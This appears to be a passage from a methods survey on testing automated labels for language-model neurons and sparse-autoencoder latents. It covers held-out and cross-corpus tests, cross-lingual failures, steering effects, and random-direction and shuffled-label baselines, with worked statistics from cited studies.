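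van der Ben and colleagues estimated this lasting share for sparse autoencoders trained on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Five times over, they drew ten passages at random from each latent's hundred strongest, had a model write a label, and scored it. For detection, the lasting share of the variance was 18% on Pythia and 7% on Apertus. For simulation it was about zero on both. The ten highest-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as chance would predict, and with some 250 latents to choose from, chance predicts less than one latent in common. A team that showed off its ten best latents would have shown a different ten if the draw had gone otherwise.

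Small tests probably account for part of this. Their detection test used ten firing and ten silent examples, and at that size the standard deviation of a worthless label's score is 0.13 rather than 0.058. Each draw also produced a new label, so the figures mix changes in the labels with chance variation in the scoring. Either way, a hand-picked latent's score means little until another draw gives a similar one.

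### Retesting the labels that scored highest

Huang and colleagues ran an early and severe test of this kind in 2023. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose GPT-4 labels had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's simulation test.

To check whether a neuron fired on what its label covered, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. To check whether the neuron also fired on anything else, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated it and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each token fit the label. They reviewed the generated data by hand and found more than 95% of the sentences valid.

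The neurons fired on 64% of the examples that their labels covered (the study's precision), and the labels covered 50% of the examples on which the neurons fired (its recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired labels with random neurons, the F1 score was 0.00. So the labels carried information about their neurons, but far less than a score of 0.8 suggests. For instance, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

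The original simulation score had a correlation of only −0.1 with F1, so it did not help to pick out the better labels. However, all 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range, which weakens this evidence against simulation. The new test also counted any activation above zero as firing, so a label that described only strong activations well would have scored lower for every weak one it missed.

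Still, a poor label could have scored well, because each original test used only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". Only an excerpt containing "2001" would expose the error. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label would almost always get a perfect score.

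They also tested whether the labelled neurons affected the model's output. In one example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is", but with a neuron's value copied from a run on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should become 2001. On most tasks, sets of neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels changed the output about as often as random sets of the same size. Sets chosen because their activations tracked the relevant tokens changed it much more often, so there were neurons that affected the output, but choosing by label mostly missed them.

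### Sanity checks for the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues later used two checks to test 18 measures for scoring labels. Each check starts with a correct record of which inputs contain a neuron's concept, then introduces errors into it. The first check unmarks half of the inputs that contain the concept, as if the label were too narrow. The second marks an equal number of inputs that don't contain it, as if the label were too broad. A usable measure should give a lower score in both cases.

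Only five measures reliably detected both labels that were too narrow and labels that were too broad: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (the number of inputs that two sets share, divided by the number in either), and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). AUROC usually detected labels that were too narrow but often missed ones that were too broad. Correlation also failed when Oikarinen and colleagues computed it as in the simulation test, on a mixture of the strongest examples and random ones. In their last experiment, they used neurons whose concepts they already knew, many of them in the output layers of classifiers, and tested how well each measure separated correct from incorrect labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88 over ordinary samples but only 0.66 over the mixture.

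AUROC is a poor measure of a label's accuracy because most latents fire rarely. Suppose a latent fires on one passage in 1,000, and its label predicts firing on all of those passages and on an equal number of others. Half of the label's positive predictions are wrong, and F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. AUROC falls only from 1 to 0.9995, because the false positives are a tiny share of the passages on which the latent doesn't fire.

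A detection test with equal numbers of firing and silent passages can overstate how precise a label is on ordinary text, where the latent fires rarely. If a label leads the grader to accept 95% of the firing passages and 2% of the silent ones, the AUROC is 0.965. But if the latent fires on 1,000 of a million ordinary passages, the grader would accept 950 of those and about 20,000 others, so fewer than one in twenty accepted passages would activate the latent.

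A researcher can keep the balanced test and correct for this by recalculating precision at the latent's real firing rate, but she will need many passages where the latent does not fire. Zero false alarms in 50 such passages is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6%, which would make precision very low for this latent.

### Designing a held-out test

Researchers should split the data into a labelling set and a test set before labelling anything, and they should split it by document rather than by passage. Two paragraphs of the same court judgment share names, phrases and a subject, so if one suggests the label, the other is barely new data for testing it. Near-duplicate documents, such as copies of the same news story, should also go in the same set.

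Passages from one document are also not independent evidence. Treating them as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. If 50 passages on which the latent fires come in groups of five from ten documents, and results within a document have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only about as much information as 17 independent passages. Taking one passage per document avoids the problem. If the latent is too rare for that, the researcher can at least compute the uncertainty over documents rather than passages.

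The firing examples should cover the latent's whole range of activation. Paulo and colleagues sorted each latent's activations into ten equal groups and took ten test examples from each. The labeller described one latent as representing buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, when it was given only the strongest examples. It wrote a wider label that also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy when it was given examples from across the whole range. Detection accuracy over the full range was 0.74 for the narrow label and 0.93 for the wide one.

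Labelling from the whole range does not always work better. For a latent that fires on descriptions of food, the strongest examples led to a label with 0.89 accuracy, while the wider sample led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. Researchers can reasonably try both methods and choose between them on a separate set of examples, as long as the final test covers the whole range and uses passages that influenced neither the labels nor the choice.

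Silent examples should be chosen more carefully than they usually are. Most latents fire on less than 0.1% of text, so random silent passages tend to have nothing in common with the firing ones, and even a crude label is enough to tell them apart. For example, random passages will not show whether a latent fires on the word "judge" in general or only in legal contexts, because few of them contain the word. The test should therefore include near misses, such as a passage about a judge at a baking contest. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding near misses through other latents with similar decoder directions. Passages that activate one of these latents but not the one under test are often the ones a loose label gets wrong. Researchers should report scores on near misses and random passages separately, because a combined score depends on the proportions they chose.

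Before opening the test data, the researcher should write down the label's exact wording, the grader and its instructions, the measure, and the result that would count as failure. The wording matters because paraphrasing a label can change its score. van der Ben and colleagues had each label rephrased three times without changing its meaning. Detection scores stayed fairly stable, but fuzzing scores shifted so much that only about a quarter of their variance reflected consistent differences between latents. The same model produced and graded the paraphrases, so detection scores might be less stable with an independent grader.

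Revising labels is fine in itself. OpenAI raised its scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to each label, then revising the label using the neuron's activations on them. But when a test result prompts a revision, the test set becomes labelling data, and the new label has to be tested on another set. Researchers would do well to reserve that set at the start.

The grader should be a different model from the labeller, preferably from a different developer, and a person should check a sample of the grader's answers. If the budget allows, the researcher should also repeat the whole procedure with new labelling examples, because a single run cannot show how much the label depends on which passages the labeller read.

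### What new examples from the same source cannot reveal

A label can pass a test that follows all of these rules and still work on only one kind of text. For example, splitting a news archive by document leaves the same mixture of subjects in both parts, so the test doesn't cover other kinds of text. OpenAI gave a similar warning about its own results, saying that a high-scoring label could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text because it only describes a correlation.

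A held-out test cannot show that a direction is special, because a random direction also ranks new passages consistently. Huang and colleagues and Paulo and colleagues both used a control that attaches labels to the wrong neurons or latents. This control shows only that a label fits its own neuron or latent better than an unrelated label would, and a correct label for a random direction would also pass it. To learn whether the direction matters, the researcher has to replace it with a random one, label the random direction from its own strongest examples, and put that label through the same held-out test.

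## Testing a label on several kinds of text

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the apparent meaning of neuron 221 in BERT changed with each corpus they tried. A label based on any one corpus would have passed a held-out test on that corpus. Multi-distribution labelling is designed to catch this problem.

### From corpora to a table of scores

The researcher first chooses corpora that differ in topic, genre, language and form (such as sentence length, layout, and whether the text is prose, dialogue or computer code). If two corpora differ in all four ways, she won't know which difference changed the label, so it helps to include some pairs that differ in only one way, such as the same news stories in two languages. She splits each corpus into a labelling set and a test set.

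She then has the latent labelled separately on each corpus. Whoever labels it on contracts must not see the label or the top passages from the recipes, because they would then look for food in the contracts. If a language model does the labelling, she must start a new conversation for each corpus.

Finally, she scores every label on the test passages of every corpus. Three corpora give three labels, so there are nine scores. The invented scores below are F1 scores, which combine a label's precision and recall.

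| Outcome | Label and its source | Recipes | Contracts | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad concept | "lengths of time" (recipes) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| | "periods of time" (contracts) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| | "how long things last" (novels) | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| A unit with several meanings | "baking" (recipes) | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| | "deadlines" (contracts) | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
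| | "farewells" (novels) | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| A corpus-bound illusion | "baking" (recipes) | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| | "deadlines" (contracts) | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| | "farewells" (novels) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.69 |

When the latent tracks one broad concept, all nine scores are high. The labels differ in wording but pick out nearly the same passages.

The other two outcomes are hard to tell apart because in both, each label works only on the corpus that suggested it. But a unit with several meanings responds to baking, deadlines and farewells wherever they occur. In the illusion, "baking" describes only the recipes that happen to lie furthest along the direction, and baking in a novel has no particular effect.

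To separate the two explanations, the researcher can look at passages where a concept appears outside its usual corpus. Suppose the latent fires on 100 of the test passages from novels, and 12 passages in that test set are about baking. If the latent has several meanings, it might fire on 10 of those 12, which gives the label "baking" a precision of 83%. Its F1 is still only 2 × 10 / (12 + 100) = 0.18, because the label doesn't cover the farewells that also make the latent fire. If the label is an illusion, the latent might fire on 1 of the 12, for a precision of 8% and an F1 of 0.02. Both F1 scores are low enough to look like failures, but the precision differs by a factor of ten.

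Twelve passages are too few to rely on, so she should collect a hundred baking scenes from novels and do the same for the other concepts. If the latent fires on most of them, "baking, deadlines or farewells" becomes a serious candidate for the label. She should then test it on a fourth corpus, because she made the list after seeing the first three.

Low scores can also mean that the labels are too narrow. For example, a latent that responds to durations everywhere might be labeled "cooking times" on one corpus and "notice periods" on another, and each label would then fail on the other corpus.

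### How much labels vary by chance

Some differences in the table will be noise. Van der Ben and colleagues labelled and scored the same latents independently on four corpora: the Pile (the mixed collection used to train the autoencoders), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia, and code from GitHub. Differences between latents that held across corpora accounted for 15% of the variance in detection scores on Pythia-160M and 41% on Apertus-8B. For simulation scores, the figures were 3% and 16%. This instability was not visible in the averages, since the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four corpora.

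The ten latents with the best simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 slightly less than chance would predict, even though the two corpora are similar. Some latents may be specialised for one kind of text, but scores also changed a lot when van der Ben and colleagues drew new labelling passages from a single corpus. A change of score between corpora is therefore weak evidence that the corpus caused it.

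The researcher therefore needs at least two labels per corpus, each based on a separate sample of passages. If two recipe labels differ as much from each other as from a contract label, she has no evidence that the kind of text matters. She also needs the table's off-diagonal scores, which show how well a label from one corpus works on another. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how well a latent could be labelled on each corpus, but did not report these scores.

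### Labels across languages, scripts and rewordings

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested labels that researchers already use. The labels come from Neuronpedia, a public directory of automatically labeled latents, and describe latents from Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. The main experiments used the 27-billion-parameter model.

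Serbian has two alphabets, Latin and Cyrillic, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so Karne could change the script of a sentence without changing its language, wording or meaning. He took 300 sentences with professional translations into Serbian and Russian, and added paraphrases that native speakers checked and corrected.

Karne included only latents that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, which share a meaning but differ in script and wording. A language model then read each label and discarded about a third of the latents, mostly because their labels described surface features such as spelling or formatting. Karne checked whether the remaining latents also fired on other versions of the same sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which they did not fire, using labels written by Claude Sonnet.

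| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

As a control, Karne paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length in the same language and script. The latents did not activate on 77% to 96% of these unrelated sentences, so they were not activating on everything. Labels from a second model, Gemini Flash Lite, gave a similar pattern.

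The comparison between scripts is the cleanest. At layer 53, the latents missed Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as the same sentences in Latin script (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48). There was no clear difference at layer 16. The gap also grew with depth in smaller Gemma models. Karne suggests that the models saw less Serbian Cyrillic in training, which fits the order of the miss rates, but he did not test this.

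The gap between English and Serbian is harder to interpret. At layer 53, the latents missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English, but Karne had selected them for firing on the English original. This selection makes the English miss rate look low, so he treats the size of the gap as an upper limit.

He also recorded each latent only at the last token of the sentence. A latent labelled "Olympic athletes" could fire on the word "skier" in the middle of a sentence, be inactive at the last token, and count as a miss. This may affect languages differently, since word order and the number of tokens vary by language.

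In a manual check of 60 misses, 92% of the labels fitted the latent's top-activating examples at least partly, but only 58% of the missed sentences contained the labelled concept even in part. In one of Karne's published misses, a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but did not fire on the Serbian Cyrillic version. If a sentence has nothing to do with the label, the label is right to predict that the latent will not fire, and its error is failing to predict the firing on the other versions. Nobody checked how often the concept was present when the latents did fire, so the failure rate cannot be corrected.

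The 34.6% is therefore not the share of labels that are wrong. The study gives good evidence that latents which respond to a sentence in two languages often don't respond to it in a third, and that their labels don't indicate this. Karne found about the same ratio between the scripts when he included latents regardless of what their labels described, which suggests that the latents themselves respond unevenly, so a better labeller could describe the unevenness but not remove it.

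### Ordinary and steered text

Researchers can also produce a new kind of text by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations as the model generates text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that researchers usually check a label at only one steering strength. Their grid varies the strength and whether they add one latent's direction, several directions together, or a random direction.

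One of their latents, in the small model Qwen3-1.7B, had the working label "AI self-disclaimer" because its strongest examples included phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts". When they asked the model questions about itself, 87.5% of its unsteered answers contained a disclaimer. Adding more of the latent's direction reduced that figure to 34.4% at a moderate positive strength and to zero at twice that strength. It should not have fallen if the label described the latent's effect. At the moderate strength, the model often wrote in a contemplative, philosophical voice instead.

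Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then had Claude Opus 4.7 label the latent again without telling it which texts were steered. Two separate runs on the four ordinary answers with the highest activations produced labels about introspective reflection on personal thoughts and growth. Two runs on twelve answers steered at the moderate strength both produced the label "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". No run produced the original label.

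They call this result qualitative, and it covers only one latent and sixteen texts. The words "any topic" also have a simpler explanation. The ordinary texts all answered introspective questions, while half of the prompts for the steered texts asked for a soup recipe, an account of how a car engine works, or instructions for changing a tyre. A fairer comparison would use unsteered answers to the same prompts. The agreement between runs is weak support because both used the same model.

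Steering also damaged much of the text. Only 12 of 96 steered answers to the questions about the model avoided heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 unsteered ones. Steering a latent in Gemma-2-2B had a cleaner effect, reducing disclaimers from 97% to 61% of answers and making the model write as "we" in all of them, while the text stayed about as varied as before. But Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not relabel that latent blind, and they do not estimate how common such cases are.

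Even with a better experiment, a label based on steered text would describe how adding the direction changes the output, not when the latent fires. The two kinds of label can differ and both be correct, so researchers should report steered text separately from the table of corpora.

### Breaking shortcuts, and labels with a stated scope

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an explanation of a real mechanism should predict what happens under controlled changes that keep the mechanism intact and break competing shortcuts. A shortcut is a property that occurs with the supposed cause in familiar data. In recipes, for example, baking occurs with flour, oven temperatures and short commands, so a latent labelled "baking" could be responding to any of these. A researcher could test the latent on a conversation between two friends about a loaf of bread, which involves baking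 without the commands and temperatures, and on instructions for roasting a chicken, which have commands and temperatures but no baking.

Testing a label on more corpora may not rule out a shortcut, because the same shortcut can survive in all of them. If the label fails after a controlled change to the text, the failure is informative because the researcher knows what she changed.

There is some evidence that a network's internal patterns on familiar data can predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks, similar in design to language models, on artificial tasks that several rules could solve perfectly. Patterns of attention (how strongly the network draws on each earlier part of the input) on the familiar data predicted which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar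 data. But when they disabled parts of the networks, they found that the patterns could suppress the rule they predicted. A label that passes tests on every kind of text may likewise be a reliable sign of a behaviour without describing its cause.

One objection is that a narrow label can be correct. "Baking, in English recipes" is a good description of a latent that responds to baking only in English recipes. Bolukbasi and colleagues' results suggest that such cases are common. Between 23% and 30% of their neuron and token pairs were monotonic in any single corpus, but only 1.9% were monotonic in all four.

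It would also be unreasonable to expect a label to hold on all text. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves a theorem about simplified explanations of prediction models. Suppose an explanation's average error is within 0.02 of the model's on familiar data, but exceeds it by 0.5 in some rare region. If a dataset draws (0.1 + 0.02) / 0.5 = 24% of its examples from that region, the explanation's average error on that dataset is at least 0.1 higher than the model's. The theorem does not cover labels for latents, but a short label is also a simplification, and someone who searches long enough will probably find text on which it fails.

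A label should therefore come with a scope, such as "English recipes" or "prose in English and Russian". A user should be able to tell whether a text falls within the scope without looking at the latent. The researcher should set the scope before the final test, because otherwise she can narrow it after each failure until it covers only the passages that worked. She must still test for shortcuts within the scope. For example, a latent labelled "baking" might respond only to ovens, which she can check with English recipes that involve baking without one.

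The scope matters most when someone else relies on the label. Karne gives the example of an auditor who watches a latent labelled "deception". If the latent responds mainly to English, the auditor could miss deceptive text in Serbian. An auditor who saw the label "deception, tested in English only" would know that the latent might not respond to deception in other languages.

### Choices that decide the result

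The corpora need to differ enough for the test to be more than another held-out test, but if they differ too much, the latent may not fire often enough to be labelled. Of 258 Pythia latents that fired at least once in van der Ben and colleagues' samples, 190 fired in all four corpora, and only 121 had ten or more firing passages in each. A study that requires ten passages per corpus will leave out latents that fire less often, and its results may not apply to them. Larger corpora help, but it can also be informative when a latent doesn't fire. A latent labelled "court rulings" would be expected not to fire on computer code, so if it never does, the researcher should record that it didn't fire instead of giving the label a failed score.

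A label may also fail on text unlike the autoencoder's training data. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that training an autoencoder to reconstruct familiar activations does not guarantee how its latents behave on unfamiliar ones. A latent may detect only part of a new concept, or not activate even though the network's activations contain the relevant information. It is therefore sensible to test a label on corpora ranging from similar to the training data to very different from it, to see where the label begins to fail.

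The threshold for counting a latent as active can change what it appears to mean. Suppose a latent's activation reaches 10 on baking recipes but never exceeds 3 on contracts, and the contract passages that activate it most concern deadlines. With an absolute threshold of 5, the latent counts as inactive on contracts. If the researcher instead takes the top 1% of passages in each corpus, "deadlines" looks like a second meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ten highest activations of BERT neurons in two corpora and found that the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the remaining cases, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other.

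An absolute threshold is better for finding what a latent responds to strongly. A separate threshold for each corpus is better when activations are generally higher in some kinds of text than in others, but it always produces some top passages, even if their activations are weak. Karne used the absolute threshold learned for each latent in training, so a slightly weaker response in Serbian can count as a complete miss. Researchers should report results under both kinds of threshold, along with the activations themselves.

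Another option is to rank all the text together and check where the top passages come from. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), each set of strongest examples came from at least two parts of the Pile. This check is quick and useful, but the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur, for instance if a neuron reaches its maximum only in ordinary prose.

Someone also has to decide whether two labels mean the same thing. Bolukbasi and colleagues grouped equivalent descriptions by hand to get their average of 2.5 patterns per neuron. Their list for one corpus includes both "military conflict" and "war history", and a stricter or looser judge would have reached a different average. Automatic text-similarity measures can't replace this judgment, since van der Ben and colleagues found that labels got high similarity ratings even when their scores varied widely.

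A better method is to compare the predictions each label gives. For one latent in Karne's study, Claude Sonnet wrote "mice" and Gemini wrote "animals in studies". Both labels fit a passage about laboratory mice, but only Gemini's fits a trial with monkeys and only Claude's fits a mouse in a kitchen. A grader can apply both labels to the same passages, including some that only one label should fit, without knowing which corpus or labeller each label came from. If the predictions nearly always match, the difference in wording does not matter. Otherwise, the next step is to run the passages on which they differ through the network.

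## Choosing a random baseline

A direction's label can hold on unseen text and on several corpora even if thousands of other directions do just as well. To rule this out, a researcher replaces the part of the analysis the claim is about with something random and keeps everything else the same. If she claims one direction in a layer tracks French text, she should replace that direction with a random one but keep the network, the corpora, the labeller and the grader. If she changed the grader too, she could not tell which change had lowered the score.

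The right baseline therefore depends on the claim.

| Random part | What stays the same | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Examples shown to the labeller | Corpus, labeller, instructions | The top-ranked examples share a theme |
| Direction, with all directions equally likely | Network, text, labelling, scoring | This direction does better than an arbitrary one |
| Direction, drawn to match the activations' covariance | As above, plus the tendency to lie where activations vary most | The direction does better than others that lie where activations vary a lot |
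| Labels used to fit a probe or direction | Activations, fitting method, usually label frequencies | The result depends on the concept and not just on the method's ability to fit anything |
| One part of a sparse autoencoder, frozen at random values | Network, text, training of the other parts | Learning that part improved the result |
| Network weights | Architecture, text, the whole analysis | Training produced what the method found |
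| Input vectors | Trained weights above the input | The result depends on the text |

Two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same result. In the BERT experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, the neurons' top sentences did much better than random sentences but no better than the top sentences for random directions.

### The geometry of random directions

An isotropic random direction is drawn so that all directions are equally likely. To draw one in a layer with *d* neurons, a researcher samples *d* independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and divides the resulting vector by its Euclidean norm.

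The squared entries of a random unit vector in *d* dimensions add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages 1/*d*. If we rotate the axes so that a fixed unit vector lies along the first one, its cosine with the random vector is the random vector's first entry. That entry averages zero, so its standard deviation is 1/√*d*. For BERT's 768 dimensions this is 0.036, so about 95% of random directions have a cosine between −0.07 and 0.07 with the direction the researcher is testing.

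Measurements agree with the formula. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), an audit of methods that change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, drew 320 isotropic directions in the language model Qwen3-14B. The model's activations have 5,120 entries, so the formula predicts a spread of 0.014 in the cosines, and the measured spread was also 0.014.

A random isotropic direction is nearly orthogonal to the direction under test and to nearly every other direction of interest. It is a suitable baseline for the claim that the tested direction beats an arbitrary one, but many directions could pass that test for an uninteresting reason.

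### Matching the covariance of the activations

Activations vary much more along some directions than others. The diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of each neuron, and the other entries measure how pairs of neurons vary together. The variance of the scores along a unit vector *v* is *v*ᵀΣ*v*, the sum of all entries Σᵢⱼ, each multiplied by *v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ.

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons with variances of 100 and 1. A researcher is interested in the direction (0.96, 0.28), along which the variance is

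0.96² × 100 + 0.28² × 1 = 92.2.

Isotropic directions have an average variance of 50.5, and only 18% of them have a higher variance than hers. Her direction looks unusual only because it lies 16 degrees from the axis along which nearly all the variation happens.

To draw a covariance-matched direction, she draws a random point from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, then divides it by its length. Here, she draws two standard normal numbers, multiplies the first by 10 (the square root of 100), and rescales the pair to length 1. The variance along such directions averages 91, and 79% of them have higher variance than hers, so her direction is slightly below typical for this baseline.

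The difference is larger in layers of realistic size. In a layer of 768 uncorrelated neurons, where one has variance 100 and the rest have variance 1, about 11% of covariance-matched directions have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5 with the high-variance neuron. For an isotropic direction, a cosine of 0.5 would be almost 14 standard deviations from the mean. Since a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, its decoder directions are likely to align with high-variance directions, and so to score higher than isotropic ones on any measure that increases with variance.

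In a real layer the neurons are correlated, so the researcher estimates Σ from a sample of activations and uses standard software to find a matrix *L* with *LL*ᵀ = Σ. She then multiplies *L* by a list of standard normal numbers and rescales the result. She can get the same distribution of directions without computing Σ by subtracting the average activation from each activation in the sample, multiplying each result by its own standard normal number, adding them up, and rescaling the sum.

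In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) used matched directions to re-examine a result about sparse autoencoders. Wes Gurnee had found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions much more than moving it the same distance in an isotropic direction, so the autoencoders' errors seemed unusually harmful. Lee and Heimersheim moved the activation along the difference between two random points drawn to match the real activations' mean and covariance. In the middle layer they studied most closely, these moves changed the predictions about as much as the autoencoders' errors did. The agreement was looser in some other layers, so the isotropic baseline probably explains much of the gap Gurnee found but not all of it.

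The same comparison gave less favorable results for the autoencoders' latents. Moving an activation along a decoder direction always had more effect than moving it along an isotropic random direction, but only some autoencoders' directions had more effect than the matched baseline. Autoencoders that kept fewer latents active did better.

Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in an earlier matched baseline, which moved each activation towards a random point. This subtracts some of the original activation as well as adding something random, and the subtraction accounted for part of the baseline's effect. Taking the difference between two unrelated points avoids this problem.

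Covariance matching can also make a baseline too strict. If a concept accounts for much of the variation in a layer, matched directions will partly align with that concept and share some of its effect. Luo and colleagues measured this alignment for directions drawn at random from the eight dimensions in which their activations varied most. The cosines with the direction under test had a spread of 0.338, compared with 0.014 for isotropic directions. The spread would be 1/√8, or 0.354, if the tested direction lay wholly within those eight dimensions, so it lay mostly within them. A direction that fails to beat a matched baseline may still be meaningful, which is a good reason to report results for both matched and isotropic baselines.

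### Matching firing rate, strength and search

Most latents fire rarely, but a random direction has no built-in threshold for firing. If its activations centre on zero and the researcher counts every positive activation as firing, it fires on about half of all tokens, and this alone can give it a good F1 score. The uninformative label "any text" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the firing rate *p*, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). That is 0.67 for the random direction and 0.002 for a latent that fires on one token in 1,000. For a fair comparison, the researcher should set the random direction's threshold so that it fires as often as the latent, in this case on its top 0.1% of tokens.

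If she adds directions to the activations, she also needs to match their strength. The usual way is to give the added vectors the same length, or norm. But equal lengths can disturb a network unequally. Luo and colleagues point out that for a small added vector of length *c* along *v*, the change in the network's output probabilities is roughly

½*c*²*v*ᵀ*Fv*,

where the matrix *F* describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. If *v*ᵀ*Fv* is 4 along one direction and 1 along another, vectors of equal length disturb the output four times as much along the more sensitive direction, and halving the length there restores the balance. They therefore chose each vector's length so that all of them changed the predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses both kinds of matching, along with directions built from shuffled labels.

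The random baseline should also include any search that produced the result. Suppose a team looks through 131,072 latents in a 768-dimensional layer for the one closest to a known direction for French, and finds a cosine of 0.16. A single random direction would rarely come that close, since 0.16 is more than four standard deviations from zero. But the closest of 131,072 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.16 on average, so the team has found nothing unusual.

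Comparing every direction with every other is an even larger search. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) studies the smallest angle between any two of many random directions. 131,072 random directions form about 8.6 billion pairs, and in 768 dimensions the closest pair should have a cosine of about 0.23, so two latents with that cosine aren't necessarily variants of one concept.

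Measuring how much the baseline varies also requires many random draws. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a single random direction, which changed the behaviour under study by 6.6 percentage points at one strength, so it would have been wrong to assume that random directions have no effect.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Researchers often test whether a model's activations encode a concept by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from them. A probe with enough capacity may succeed even if the activations only identify each word, because it can learn the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a baseline for this problem.

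Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so "run" might always count as an adverb. They drew the random tags so that each was about as common as in the real task. A probe can only learn such a task by memorising which word has which tag. They called the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity.

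| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the meaningless task almost as well as the real one, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely lowered accuracy on the real task and made memorising much harder. Dropout, a common way to limit a network's capacity by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably help.

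*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on a control task is due to the probe alone. Its new probing method got 74.5% on a control task of this kind, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task, although other tests had suggested that it was the most selective method. The objection is reasonable, because activations identify words and the word determines the answer in the control task, so the activations contain the information the probe needs. Low selectivity therefore shows only that a probe could have got its good score on the real task by memorising words.

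How to shuffle the labels depends on which simpler explanation the researcher wants to exclude. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, which tests whether the probe can do more than recognise positions. Another shuffled the real labels within each position, which tests whether the probe can distinguish successes from failures at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the within-position control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

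Shuffling can leave much of the original signal in place. Many directions are averages of differences between paired examples, such as a truthful answer minus a flattering one. To randomise such a direction, researchers swap the members of randomly chosen pairs, which reverses the sign of those differences. If there are three pairs and every difference is (1, 0), the shuffled average always points in the original direction or exactly opposite to it. Luo and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in Qwen3-14B, where a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. They show that adding more pairs alone does not solve the problem, because it shrinks the shuffled average and its component along the original direction at the same rate. They recommend publishing the cosines so that readers can see how much of the original direction each baseline contains.

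Even the frequency of the labels can change the conclusion. Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction is not Explanation*, predicted features of words, such as "is a bird", from BERT's word embeddings, the vectors that enter the model's first layer. They scored the method's ten highest-ranked features for each word. On one collection of 541 nouns and 2,526 features, the F1 score was 0.25. It fell to 0.01 when they replaced the whole table of features with random numbers, so 0.25 looks good by comparison.

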